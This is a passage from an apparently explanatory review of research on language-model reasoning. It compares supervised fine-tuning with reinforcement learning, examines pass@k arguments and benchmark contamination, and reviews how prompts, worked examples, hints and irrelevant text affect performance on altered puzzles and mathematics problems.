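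Lin and colleagues conclude that ordinary SFT can generalise as well as RL if the examples are right. Their results support the claim that SFT does not have to make a model ignore its prompt, but are less convincing as evidence that SFT can match RL. The examples of reasoning came from another model, Qwen3-8B, after RL on the same task, so the SFT models learned from solutions that RL had helped produce. Some of the RL runs used for comparison were also poor. In Sokoban, Llama solved only 43% of puzzles after RL, even with the commands it had trained on, so beating it there is weak evidence about what RL can do.

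They also report each model at the point in training where it had the best average result across these tests. This makes every method look somewhat better than it would if a developer had to choose that point without seeing the test results.

### Giving SFT as many attempts as RL

Reinforcement learning (RL) usually uses much more training data than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In Hou and colleagues' experiments, the model generated eight answers to each of about 17,000 mathematics problems during RL, whereas a typical SFT dataset has one correct answer per problem. Hou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve sets of questions about other subjects, including science, planning and common sense. Its average score on these rose from 33.8 before training to 43.8 after RL.

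The researchers then enlarged the SFT dataset in stages. Matching the number of problems gave about 15,000 examples, each with one correct answer. Matching the number of correct rollouts that RL produced for each problem gave about 39,000. Matching all the rollouts gave about 138,000, of which roughly 98,000 had wrong final answers. The answers came either from a larger model, Qwen3-14B, or from the RL-trained version of the model itself. The table gives the average scores outside mathematics.

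| Source of the example answers | About 15,000 examples | About 138,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Best mixture of the two | 40.1 | 44.4 |

SFT came close to RL with 39,000 correct answers and caught up with all 138,000 examples. The best mixture at that size, nine parts from the RL-trained model to one part from Qwen3-14B, scored 0.6 points higher than RL. That lead is about as large as the measurement error, and Hou and colleagues did not repeat the training to see how much the scores vary from run to run, so it is safer to call the result a tie. A second model, Qwen3-8B, gave a similar result.

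The source of the answers mattered as much as their number. SFT on examples from the larger model was seven points behind RL even with the full dataset. It caught up only when most of the examples came from a model that had already been through RL. The experiment therefore shows that imitation can pass on what RL produced, including its benefits in other subjects, but not that developers can skip RL.

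It is surprising that wrong answers helped, since RL makes wrong rollouts less likely while SFT trains the model to copy them. Hou and colleagues suggest that most of the steps in those rollouts were sound. They used two other models to grade the reasoning in samples of 10,000 wrong rollouts, and these rated it correct or mostly correct in 91% and 82% of cases. Replacing about 10,000 of the wrong rollouts with correct ones did not raise the score.

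Part of the original gap may also have little to do with reasoning. About 70% of the difference between RL and SFT on 15,000 examples from Qwen3-14B comes from two of the twelve tests, MMLU-Pro and a variant of it. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, so guessing should score at least 10%, but the SFT model scored 1.1%. A score that far below chance probably means the model often failed to give its answer in a format the scoring program could read. A developer would still have to fix such a fault, but it is not evidence that the model had memorised its training problems.

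To check whether SFT had benefited only from more computation, Hou and colleagues repeated fewer examples for about the same number of training steps, and scores outside mathematics fell. Kopiczko and colleagues had found the opposite, that repeating a few hundred examples worked better than training once on many. But Hou and colleagues' larger dataset added new solutions to the same problems, while Kopiczko and colleagues' added new problems with long solutions that the model had trouble learning to finish.

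### Rare solution methods

Hou and colleagues think the additional rollouts help because they contain unusual ways of solving problems. They used the model Qwen3-32B to label the methods in each rollout and found 138, from factoring to the pigeonhole principle. A few methods were very common and many were rare. In the dataset from the RL-trained model, 101 methods appeared at least 100 times with one rollout per problem, and 132 did with eight.

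SFT on a small dataset transfers poorly, possibly because the examples show too few methods. If nearly every example solves a type of problem by algebra, the model gets little practice in drawing a diagram or checking whether a number is odd or even, and a problem in another subject may need those methods. RL samples from the model many times, so less common methods keep appearing, and it rewards them whenever they work.

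In one test, researchers trained a model only on rollouts that used common methods. On MMLU-Pro, this model used rare methods in 455 rollouts, 40 of them correct, while a model trained on the usual mixture used them in 550, 108 of them correct. The training examples therefore affected which methods the model tried and how well it used them.

This probably does not explain much of the improvement. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so 68 more correct answers would raise the score by less than one percentage point. A model also assigned the labels, and it could give one rollout several. The rare methods may reflect broader variety in the larger dataset, which the counts only partly capture.

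### Training length, example quality and the starting model

Some studies that found poor transfer from SFT may have stopped training too early. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* reproduced the usual result by training Qwen3-14B for one pass through its mathematics examples with long reasoning. The model improved greatly at mathematics but only slightly at some other subjects, and it became worse at following instructions. After eight passes, it scored 68.9% on an instruction-following test, up from 64.2% before training.

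Early in training, the model wrote very long answers and often repeated itself without making progress. As its accuracy recovered, its answers became shorter and the correct ones contained more checking. Unusually long answers may therefore be a sign that a model has copied the style of reasoning but has not yet learned to use it. Developers could easily monitor for this sign, although the study shows only that the two are correlated.

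Training on poor examples could do lasting damage. The study also trained the model on human-written solutions to the same problems, which were short and of mixed quality, and some had missing steps. The model's score fell from 37.5% to 20.4% on coding and from 64.2% to 52.8% on following instructions. A researcher who used only this dataset would have concluded that SFT harms generalisation, even though training on better answers to the same questions improved it.

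The results also depended on the starting model. With identical examples and training, Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights all recovered from the early decline, and the largest gained most. The weakest model, with 1.7 billion weights, never gained much.

The study also compared SFT with GRPO, using the same 14-billion-weight model, the same problems and the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, and the results on general abilities were mixed. But the SFT examples came from Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, while GRPO learned from the smaller model's own attempts. The study also did not equalise total computation. It shows that training on a stronger model's examples can work better than training on a model's own attempts, but RL may still be the better choice when no stronger model is available.

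The line between the two kinds of training is becoming less clear. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey, lists overfitting and limited generalisation among the weaknesses of standard SFT. Much of the work it reviews tries to correct these by making SFT more like RL:

- Some methods replace an expert's answers with the model's own correct ones, or have the model rewrite the expert's answers, so that training changes its existing habits less.
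- Other methods give each example or token its own weight in the loss, based for instance on how confident the model already is.
- Hybrid methods combine both kinds of training. Some use SFT for problems on which every attempt fails and RL for problems the model can sometimes solve. Another imitates the opening of an expert's answer and then uses RL on the model's own continuation.

Sending hopeless problems to SFT makes sense, because GRPO teaches the model nothing from a problem on which every rollout is wrong.

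### Does RL add ability or bring it out?

RL can only reward solutions that the model produces. It might teach the model new ways of reasoning, or make it more likely to produce solutions it could already have found by luck. To find out which, researchers give the pre-RL model many attempts at each problem.

Their measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then for that problem

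pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, its pass@1 on that problem is 0.02. Its pass@100, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds, is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.87.

An invented example shows how RL can raise one of these figures and lower the other. Suppose a test has two problems. Before RL, the model solves problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After RL, it solves A on 90% of attempts and never solves B. The average pass@k over the two problems is then as follows.

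| Attempts per problem (k) | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.50 |

The RL-trained model is a much better choice for someone who needs an answer on the first attempt, but the model from before RL training is better for someone who can check 100 answers.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after reinforcement learning (RL). The models had 7 to 32 billion weights and were tested on problems in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the models from before RL overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-weight model solved about 9% more of the problems before RL than after, given 128 attempts at each. During one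 training run, the average success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

Yue and colleagues also found that, on a set of competition problems, the earlier model could solve almost all the problems that the RL-trained model could. The earlier model also gave a high probability to the RL-trained model's written solutions, which suggests it might have produced them itself, but this check covered only two problems. The researchers conclude that current RL makes a model find correct solutions more efficiently but does not teach it fundamentally new ones.

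A model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right number through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, the earlier model had answered 25 such questions correctly, and at least one solution was sound for 24 of them. The RL-trained model had at least one sound solution for 23 of 25. The coding results showed the same pattern and are stronger evidence, because a program rarely passes all its tests by chance.

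SFT on a stronger model's answers, known as *distillation*, enabled a model with seven billion weights to solve more problems than the original at every number of attempts. The answers came from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. This suggests that imitation taught the model something new while reward mostly strengthened what it could already do, which is nearly the reverse of Chu and colleagues' slogan. The results are compatible because Chu and colleagues measured whether a model could still apply its skill under a new rule, while Yue and colleagues measured how many problems it could solve at all. The training examples also differed, since DeepSeek-R1's answers contain long reasoning and the card-game examples contained little more than a formula.

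### Replies to the claim that RL adds nothing new

Hou and colleagues describe several studies that at least partly disagree with Yue and colleagues. Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. By that measure, RL did extend what a model could solve. Liu and colleagues trained for much longer and found strategies that the original model could not reach. Sun and colleagues found that RL-trained models could combine skills they had learned separately, but remained weak on tasks that needed a truly different approach.

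These findings suggest that the amount and variety of RL matter. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more RL would take a model beyond what it could do before RL. They tested open models from 2024 and 2025, and their results may not hold for the largest current systems, which have had far more training. An OpenAI model solved an open mathematical problem in May 2026, but this does not settle the question, because a correct solution does not show whether the same model could have found it before RL, given enough attempts.

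The dispute is also partly about what it means for a model to "have" an ability. If k is large enough, even random typing will eventually produce a correct proof, so the definition needs some limit on k. Yue and colleagues used at most about a thousand attempts in their comparisons, which is a practical number to run. A solution that appears once in a million attempts is in some sense within the original model's range, but RL that makes it appear half the time has added something in practice.

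Good evidence supports the smaller claim that much of the benefit of RL comes from abilities already in the weights. The soft-prompt experiments also support it, because they recovered most of the gain from RL without changing the weights.

### Contamination in RL results

Contamination could make RL look better at teaching reasoning than it is. Many studies measure its gains on mathematics problems whose solutions are easy to find online. If a model has memorised some of those solutions, RL may raise its score by making it recall them more reliably. The model would still write out a chain of thought, so the improvement would look like better reasoning.

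Hou and colleagues cite work that fits this suspicion. In studies by Shao and colleagues and others, models improved at mathematics, under some conditions, even when the rewards were random. A random reward carries no information about which answers are correct, so the improvement must have come from something the model already had. This could be stored answers or useful habits, such as finishing an answer in the right format. A higher score after RL is therefore not enough to prove that the model learned from correct answers. These results do not show how much of any particular gain came from contamination.

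Contamination could also distort the evidence against RL. If the original model has memorised an answer but rarely produces it, the answer may still appear once in several hundred attempts, which would raise that model's pass@k and make RL seem to add less. Contamination is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because Yue and colleagues also found the pattern on coding problems published between August 2024 and January 2025, which the models were less likely to have seen.

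Changing the rule of a task is a better test of reasoning, since a memorised answer then becomes wrong. Chu and colleagues found that RL improved performance on tasks with new card values and direction words. These gains are smaller than many reported on public mathematics tests, but they are harder to attribute to recall. Researchers could check any claimed improvement from RL in the same way, by measuring it on both the original problems and altered versions.

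### What this means for prompting

A prompt can supply facts or methods, but otherwise it can only bring out what the model has already learned. If RL does much the same for many problems, the gap between a well-prompted model and an RL-trained one may be smaller than published comparisons suggest. Yue and colleagues kept their comparison simple by giving the original models no worked examples in the prompt, and these models often produced badly formatted or meaningless answers. Examples might have raised their success rate on the first attempt.

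Repeated sampling can replace some RL when a quick and reliable check is available. A programmer who can run tests on 100 candidate programs needs only one of them to work. Without such a check, a rare correct answer is hard to find among the wrong ones, and a majority vote usually won't pick it out. RL makes the correct answer common enough that the user doesn't need to search for it.

A developer can also know that an ability is in the weights without knowing which words will bring it out. In the soft-prompt study, written instructions had almost none of the effect that the trained vectors had. If a model fails a problem in hundreds of attempts, rewording the prompt is even less likely to help. The prompt would have to contain the missing method, or the developer would have to train the model on answers from a stronger model.

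Fine-tuning can also stop later prompts from working. A model trained with one fixed set of instructions may ignore changes to them, as happened in the card game and Sokoban. Lin and colleagues' results suggest varying the instructions during SFT whenever the model will have to follow different ones in use. A simple check is to change one rule in the prompt after training and see whether the answers are correct under the new rule or the old one.

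## Prompts tested on altered versions of familiar problems

When a problem closely resembles a famous one, a model may give the answer to the famous one. Researchers have tried to prevent this with prompts that supply an instruction (read carefully, don't rely on memory), a method (the steps of a procedure) or information (a hint, or a fact the model would otherwise have to work out). Many tests combine these, so it is hard to tell which one helped. When researchers have tested them separately, instructions to take care have changed little, methods that the model probably already knew have not helped, and information has helped somewhat more. Most of the tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and current models may behave differently.

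### Instructions to be careful

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues wrote a prompt to stop models from giving stock solutions to the altered puzzles in *PHANTOM RECALL*. It forbids memorised solutions, outside knowledge, and assumptions about anything the puzzle leaves out. It tells the model to read the puzzle twice, list the given information, solve the puzzle step by step, and check the answer against the question. If information is missing, the prompt allows the model to say it cannot solve the puzzle.

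The table shows the results for five open models on the 149 altered puzzles, published in October 2025. The ordinary prompt already included an instruction to reason step by step.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Longer prompt | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 49.7% | 56.4% | 6.7 |
| Phi | 32.2% | 38.3% | 6.1 |
| Llama | 30.9% | 35.6% | 4.7 |
| InternLM | 26.8% | 36.9% | 10.1 |
| Mistral | 22.1% | 27.5% | 5.4 |

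Each gain is between 7 and 15 puzzles. Luck is unlikely to explain an improvement in all five models, but four of the five still failed more than 60% of the puzzles. The prohibitions don't account for the whole improvement, because Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that combining them with the procedure worked better than using either alone. The researchers also revised the prompt repeatedly after looking at failures on benchmark problems, which may have fitted it to puzzles of this sort.

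Some of the failures come from odd wording. In a well-known puzzle, three ants on the corners of a triangle each pick a direction at random, and the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the altered version, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they never collide. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4. One explained that it took the phrase to mean picking a direction at random, which is a reasonable reading of an odd sentence. In another puzzle, a dog crosses a river without wetting its fur, and the answer key accepts only that the dog is bald, not that the river is frozen. The longer prompt forbids "standard" interpretations that the puzzle doesn't state, so part of its benefit may have come from telling the models how literally to read the questions.

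In at least one case, the difference between models was larger than the effect of the prompt. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 59.7% of the altered puzzles, while GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, solved 29.5%. o3 solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o failed, and GPT-4o solved three that o3 failed. This suggests that training a model to reason does more than warning it in the prompt, but o3 and GPT-4o differ in other ways too. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found much smaller gaps in the other two pairs of models they compared. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 58.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 48.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 54.4% and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet 46.3%. The older Claude model also solved 25 puzzles that the newer one failed.

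Han, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Creativity or Brute Force?*, tested an instruction more cleanly. They gave seven models 242 mathematical and 236 logical brainteasers, among the hardest on a puzzle website. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Another also told the model to reason rigorously and to avoid brute force, guesswork and shortcuts. The stricter prompt raised average accuracy by 0.1 points on the mathematical puzzles and 1.5 points on the logical ones. For o3, accuracy stayed at 79.6% on the mathematical puzzles and rose from 68.4% to 71.2% on the logical ones. One puzzle is worth about 0.4 points, so these are differences of a few puzzles.

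Han and colleagues did not alter the brainteasers, so their models may have had few old answers to suppress. A warning might help more on altered puzzles like those in *PHANTOM RECALL*. But Xie and colleagues' prompts made no significant difference on Knights and Knaves either, and the best of these results for instructions is a gain of 5 to 10 points.

### Asking for step-by-step reasoning

The best-known instruction is "Let's think step by step", which Kojima and colleagues tested in 2022. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it often helped less than worked steps written for the particular task. The instruction has less effect now that many models write out steps without being asked.

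It also makes the benefit hard to measure. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, compared step-by-step answers with two kinds of direct answer. For a *requested* answer, they asked the model to give only its final answer. For a *forced* answer, they also wrote the start of the reply and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens, which left no room for reasoning.

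Models often ignored requests to answer without showing working. Across 29 open models, 43% of responses to these requests on mathematics problems were longer than 16 tokens, and about two thirds of a sample of these long responses contained a real reasoning step. On school mathematics, a third of responses were still long when the prompt forbade working under any circumstances, compared with nearly all responses when the prompt didn't mention working.

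The most accurate model they tested was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, which they ran with its reasoning mode off. On 398 competition problems, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy by 2.7 points compared with requesting an answer, and by 16.0 points compared with forcing it to answer without working. The first gain is small because the model usually does the working without being told to. It matters to someone deciding whether to add the instruction, while the larger gain matters to a developer who wants to save money by keeping answers short.

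A prompt can also unintentionally stop a model from reasoning. Ariel and colleagues showed the 29 models five solved problems that gave only the answers. On school mathematics, the share of long replies fell from 43.7% to 4.0%, and accuracy on requested answers fell by 5.7 points. When the models had to answer immediately anyway, the same examples raised accuracy by 2.9 points. The examples were therefore useful, but they led the models to copy the short format. Examples without working are a poor choice for problems that a model might answer from memory.

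These experiments mostly used models that had no reasoning mode or had it turned off. Ariel and colleagues note that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users turn reasoning off, so the old comparison between prompts with and without the sentence is now even less informative. There is little evidence about adding the sentence when a model is already reasoning. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) cites work on cognitive psychology tasks in which step-by-step prompts made reasoning models do significantly worse. It recommends telling such models to "think hard" instead. Its example is a request to count references, which one model got wrong after less than five seconds and right in a new conversation after about 400 seconds. A single case can't show that the wording matters, but a modern model plausibly gains more from extra time than from advice on how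 to use it.

### Showing the model the original problem

Worked examples usually help, but an example can supply the old solution that the model should avoid. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MATH-Perturb*, using 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a public collection from American high-school competitions. Twelve PhD students wrote two variants of each problem, both with a different answer from the original. A *simple* change, usually to the numbers, leaves the original method usable, while a *hard* change also alters little of the text but makes the original method fail.

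In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The chance that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12, because 10 of the 120 possible groups are consecutive. In the hard variant, the three speak in a set order, and the task is to find the chance that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The second speaker must now sit between the other two, which leaves 20 of the 720 possible orders, a chance of 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved this variant in half of 20 attempts. In some of the other attempts, it treated the new condition as just sitting consecutively and answered 1/12.

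Huang and colleagues then put the original problem and its solution in the prompt as an example. The table gives some of their results, published in February 2025, for models released in 2024.

| Model | Original | Simple variant | Simple, with example | Hard variant | Hard, with example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 94.6% | 78.1% | 79.2% |
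| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 77.1% | 39.4% | 43.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 49.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 36.6% | 10.0% | 10.8% |

The hard variants need more difficult mathematics, so the lower scores on them don't measure memorisation alone. After reading 20 wrong answers from each of two models, Huang and colleagues attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation. These are rough estimates from small samples. For most models, under 10% of the wrong answers matched the answer to the original problem. The models more often carried over an old method or assumption than repeated an old answer. For example, o1-mini sometimes listed every solution to an equation when the variant asked for only the smallest, because the original problem asked for all of them.

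The example helped much more on the simple variants, where its method still applied. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 15 points on these and by less than 4 on the hard variants. With the example, o1-mini solved 24 hard variants that it had failed without it, but failed 24 that it had solved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 57 that it had failed and failed 27 that it had solved. Huang and colleagues interpret the new failures as cases where the example misled the model.

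Some of those failures would probably have happened anyway, because models can give different answers to the same prompt. Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PUZZLING-BENCH*, ran two newer models twice on about 210 puzzles with identical prompts. Between 9 and 13 answers changed from right to wrong, and about as many changed from wrong to right. At that rate, the answers to 12 to 17 of Huang and colleagues' 279 problems would change in each direction by chance. The comparison is loose, since the models and puzzles differ, but it suggests that the example misled o1-mini on far fewer than 24 problems.

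On average the example did no harm, and it worked better than a random solved problem from the same branch of mathematics. With a random problem, GPT-4o scored 37.3% on the hard variants, slightly worse than with no example. The example can still do harm on individual problems that look familiar but are not. This risk applies particularly to systems that automatically search a library for similar solved problems and add them to the prompt. When Huang and colleagues ran such a search on the hard variants, it nearly always ranked the original problem first.

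They expect that fine-tuning on a narrow range of problems would mislead models in the same way, but they did not test this. The results for one model they tested, MetaMath-13B, are consistent with the idea. This open model, specialised in mathematics, solved 32.3% of the original problems from MATH's training set and 5.2% of those from its test set. It solved 7.5% of the simple variants, and 11.1% when the prompt included the original problem and its solution. It seems to have memorised solutions in training without learning a method it could apply to the variants, even with a helpful prompt.

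### Supplying the method

If a model fails because it doesn't know how to solve a problem, giving it a method in the prompt should help. The most disputed test of this is *The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple study by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), which gave reasoning models puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the minimum is 31 moves for 5 disks, 255 for 8 and 1,023 for 10.

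Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle almost perfectly with 5 disks and began to fail at about 8. The accuracy of other reasoning models also fell to near zero beyond some size. Shojaee and colleagues then put the algorithm in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry out the steps. Accuracy did not improve and still collapsed at about the same size. They argued that carrying out a known procedure should be much easier than discovering one, and concluded that reasoning models have trouble following logical steps.

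Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply published the same month and mostly written by the model Claude Opus, raised three objections:

- The full list of moves is very long. Some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short, and an automatic grader counted this as a failure to reason.
- Some versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution. Pairs of people must cross a river under certain restrictions, and with a boat for three this is impossible for six or more pairs.
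- Several models succeeded with 15 disks when Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves, although he ran too few trials for firm conclusions.

Shojaee and colleagues answered most of this criticism in a revised version, which removed the largest Hanoi puzzles and the unsolvable River Crossing ones. They pointed out that models usually made their first mistake long before running out of space, at around move 40 of the 255 needed for 8 disks. On River Crossing, most models failed with just three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. To meet the objection that models already know the Hanoi algorithm, they repeated the test with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which red and blue pieces swap sides, and found that giving models the algorithm did not help there either.

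Lawsen's third objection is useful in practice but is weak evidence of reasoning. It makes sense to ask a model for a program, because a program can make thousands of moves without error. But the program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise, so a model could write it from memory.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the effect of the output limit by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position and asking for only the next few moves. They repeated this until the model solved the puzzle or made an error. In ten trials at each size, it still did badly from about 8 disks, so long answers were not the whole problem. Two copies of the model working together in a dialogue struggled with as few as 4 disks and often moved back and forth without making progress. On solvable versions of River Crossing, the model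 reliably managed 100 pairs with a boat for four but had trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, which shows that the number of moves is a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is.

A simpler explanation for the Hanoi results is that small mistakes add up. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes all 2ⁿ − 1 moves with probability

p^(2ⁿ − 1)

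If a model had a 99.9% chance of getting each move right, it would complete 97% of Tower of Hanoi puzzles with 5 disks, 77% with 8 and 36% with 10. At 99% per move, it would complete 73%, 8% and almost none. A method in the prompt tells the model which move comes next but doesn't necessarily reduce its chance of making a mistake. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this account. Its prompts gave an explicit rule for choosing each Hanoi move, but accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, along a curve consistent with random errors accumulating. Accuracy followed a similar curve on a different task, finding the best-scoring selection from a list of numbers, even with detailed instructions in the prompt.

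This account also predicts early mistakes. With p = 0.99, half of all first mistakes would come within 69 moves, however long the puzzle was. Shojaee and colleagues' reply is therefore evidence against the output limit as the explanation, but not against accumulating errors. However, a fixed error rate doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet got nearly all of its 31-move solutions right. At a fixed rate, a model that typically makes its first mistake at around move 40 would get about half of them wrong. The error rate probably rises with the number of disks.

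These experiments show little about whether a model is reasoning or recalling. They also don't show that methods in prompts are useless, because they tested procedures that models either already knew or could not carry out reliably for long enough. A prompt could still help by giving a model a method it lacks for a problem that needs only a few steps.

### Rules that contradict training

Altered puzzles test whether a model follows the text rather than a strong expectation. Researchers can test the same thing with computer programs by changing what familiar symbols mean. In November 2026 the US institute CosmicAI described such a study in *Exploring the question "Can large language models (LLMs) condition their reasoning..."*. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues gave models the formal rules of a programming language and a program. In one version, the rules swapped the meanings of symbols such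 as "+" and "−". In another, rare characters from the Caucasian Albanian script stood for addition, subtraction and other operations. The models had to predict the program's final result, identify which rules applied, and trace what happened at each step.

Only one of the 11 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did all three tasks reliably, and it still failed on programs with more complicated structure, such as loops inside loops. The prompt contained everything the models needed, so missing information can't explain the failures.

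The swapped symbols test whether a model can set aside an old meaning. The rare characters have almost no old meaning, so failures on them must have another cause, such as trouble applying unfamiliar rules. The difficulty with nested loops also resembles the Tower of Hanoi, where a model that knows the rules still loses track over many steps. Old meanings therefore explain only part of the failures. The study also predates the newest models, as Gemini 2.5 Pro was released in 2025.

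### Hints and missing information

In Han and colleagues' tests on brainteasers, hints helped more than an instruction to be rigorous. Averaged over the seven models, a hint raised accuracy by 2.0 points on the mathematical puzzles and 3.5 on the logical ones, while the instruction raised it by 0.1 and 1.5. With a hint, DeepSeek-R1 gained most on the mathematical puzzles, going from 66.8% to 72.4%, and two models did slightly worse on them.

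Sharma and colleagues found larger effects in newer models. They collected puzzles from Puzzling Stack Exchange, a website where people post puzzles they already know the answer to. Of the 255 puzzles in their main test, 40 came with hints from the puzzle's author. In runs from October 2026, they compared two models with and without those hints.

| Model | Puzzles | With hints | Without hints | Loss (points) |
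|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, all hinted puzzles | 38 | 55.3% | 44.7% | 10.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, two or more hints | 17 | 64.7% | 41.2% | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, all hinted puzzles | 40 | 50.0% | 35.0% | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, two or more hints | 19 | 47.4% | 21.1% | 26.3 |

The two rows for all hinted puzzles show net losses of four puzzles for GPT-6.1 Sol and six for Claude Opus 5.5. On puzzles without hints, where the prompts were identical in both runs, overall accuracy changed by at most 1.4 points. Comparing the losses with that figure exaggerates the effect of the hints, because chance affects accuracy more in the set of 40 hinted puzzles than in the set of 210 without hints. Between identical runs, about two hinted puzzles would go from right to wrong and about two from wrong to right. The effect is probably real, since it appears in both models and is concentrated in puzzles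 with several hints, but its size is uncertain.

A hint supplies part of the reasoning, so a higher score with hints doesn't mean that the model reasons better. Hints are also of limited practical use because the person best able to write one usually knows the answer already. They are most useful when a user knows something about the problem that the model might overlook. In the altered surgeon riddle, a user could point out that the text names the surgeon as the boy's father and that there may be no trick. Unlike a general instruction to be careful, this hint directs the model to the words that changed.

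### Scores of current models

There is less evidence about how current models handle altered puzzles. Fascendini and colleagues tested altered riddles with extended reasoning off. Sharma and colleagues tested newer models with reasoning on, but used 255 puzzles in their original form. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 74.8% of them, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 66.1%, and the other seven models solved between 28.3% and 62.9%. Neither study shows how often a current reasoning model still gives the original puzzle's answer to an altered version.

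Comparing scores on older and newer puzzles gives an indirect check for memorised answers. All nine models did worse on puzzles from May and June 2026 than on those from 2020 or earlier. GPT-6.1 Sol, whose training data ends before May 2026, fell from 76.7% to 66.7%. This could mean that models have memorised some of the older puzzles, but the newer ones may also be harder. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 66.7% to 60.7%, though its training data runs into June 2026 and may include some of the newer puzzles. There were only 56 recent puzzles, so most of the drops are small enough to be due to chance. The three largest drops, between 16 and 24 points, were in Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.7, and two of those models also have training data that runs into June.

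## Trials that use prompting and training against the same fault

Tests of prompts alone cannot show whether training would have fixed the same fault better. Several research groups have tried both methods, or compared a trained model with a prompted one, and neither method was consistently better. Prompting worked best when researchers requested a particular check or supplied knowledge about the task, while training did better on altered school mathematics and on one set of competition problems. Hardly any of the groups put equal effort into both methods.

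### Irrelevant text and skipped checks

Reasoning models often find an answer early and spend much of their remaining chain of thought checking it. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) found that irrelevant text in the prompt makes models skip many of these checks. They put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before each of 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems. All five models they tested reasoned for less time and became less accurate.

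The plays did not seem to confuse the models. On an easier set of problems, Qwen3-32B rarely mentioned Shakespeare and reached its first candidate answer after about 700 tokens, compared with 800 when it saw only the problem. Its reasoning after that point was 36% shorter. The researchers also cut the last 64 tokens from pieces of reasoning and had the model write 64 new ones. The model stopped reasoning within those tokens 21% of the time with the problem alone and 46% of the time when 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare came first. The reasoning up to the cut was identical, so the added text must have caused the difference. The shorter reasoning reduced accuracy most on medium and hard problems.

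The first remedy was a prompt instructing the model to use "absolute maximum" effort and to test its logic against every edge case. It was the best of several wordings the researchers tried. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of reasoning tokens in brackets.

| Model | Prompt | Problem alone | With Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Ordinary | 73.8% (24,180) | 64.0% (11,876) |
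| gpt-oss-120b | Maximum effort | 73.9% (27,525) | 61.8% (13,494) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Ordinary | 74.5% (28,771) | 67.8% (16,415) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Maximum effort | 74.4% (28,755) | 70.5% (15,960) |
| Gemma 4 31B | Ordinary | 72.7% (9,240) | 67.0% (6,252) |
| Gemma 4 31B | Maximum effort | 73.8% (10,624) | 70.9% (7,198) |

Shakespeare shortened the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, by 51% with either prompt. That model solved nine fewer problems, while the other two solved 11 and 16 more, a gain of 3 to 4 points in accuracy. Chance could explain much of these small changes. If the gains are real, they did not come from longer reasoning, at least in Qwen3.5-27B, which wrote slightly less than before.

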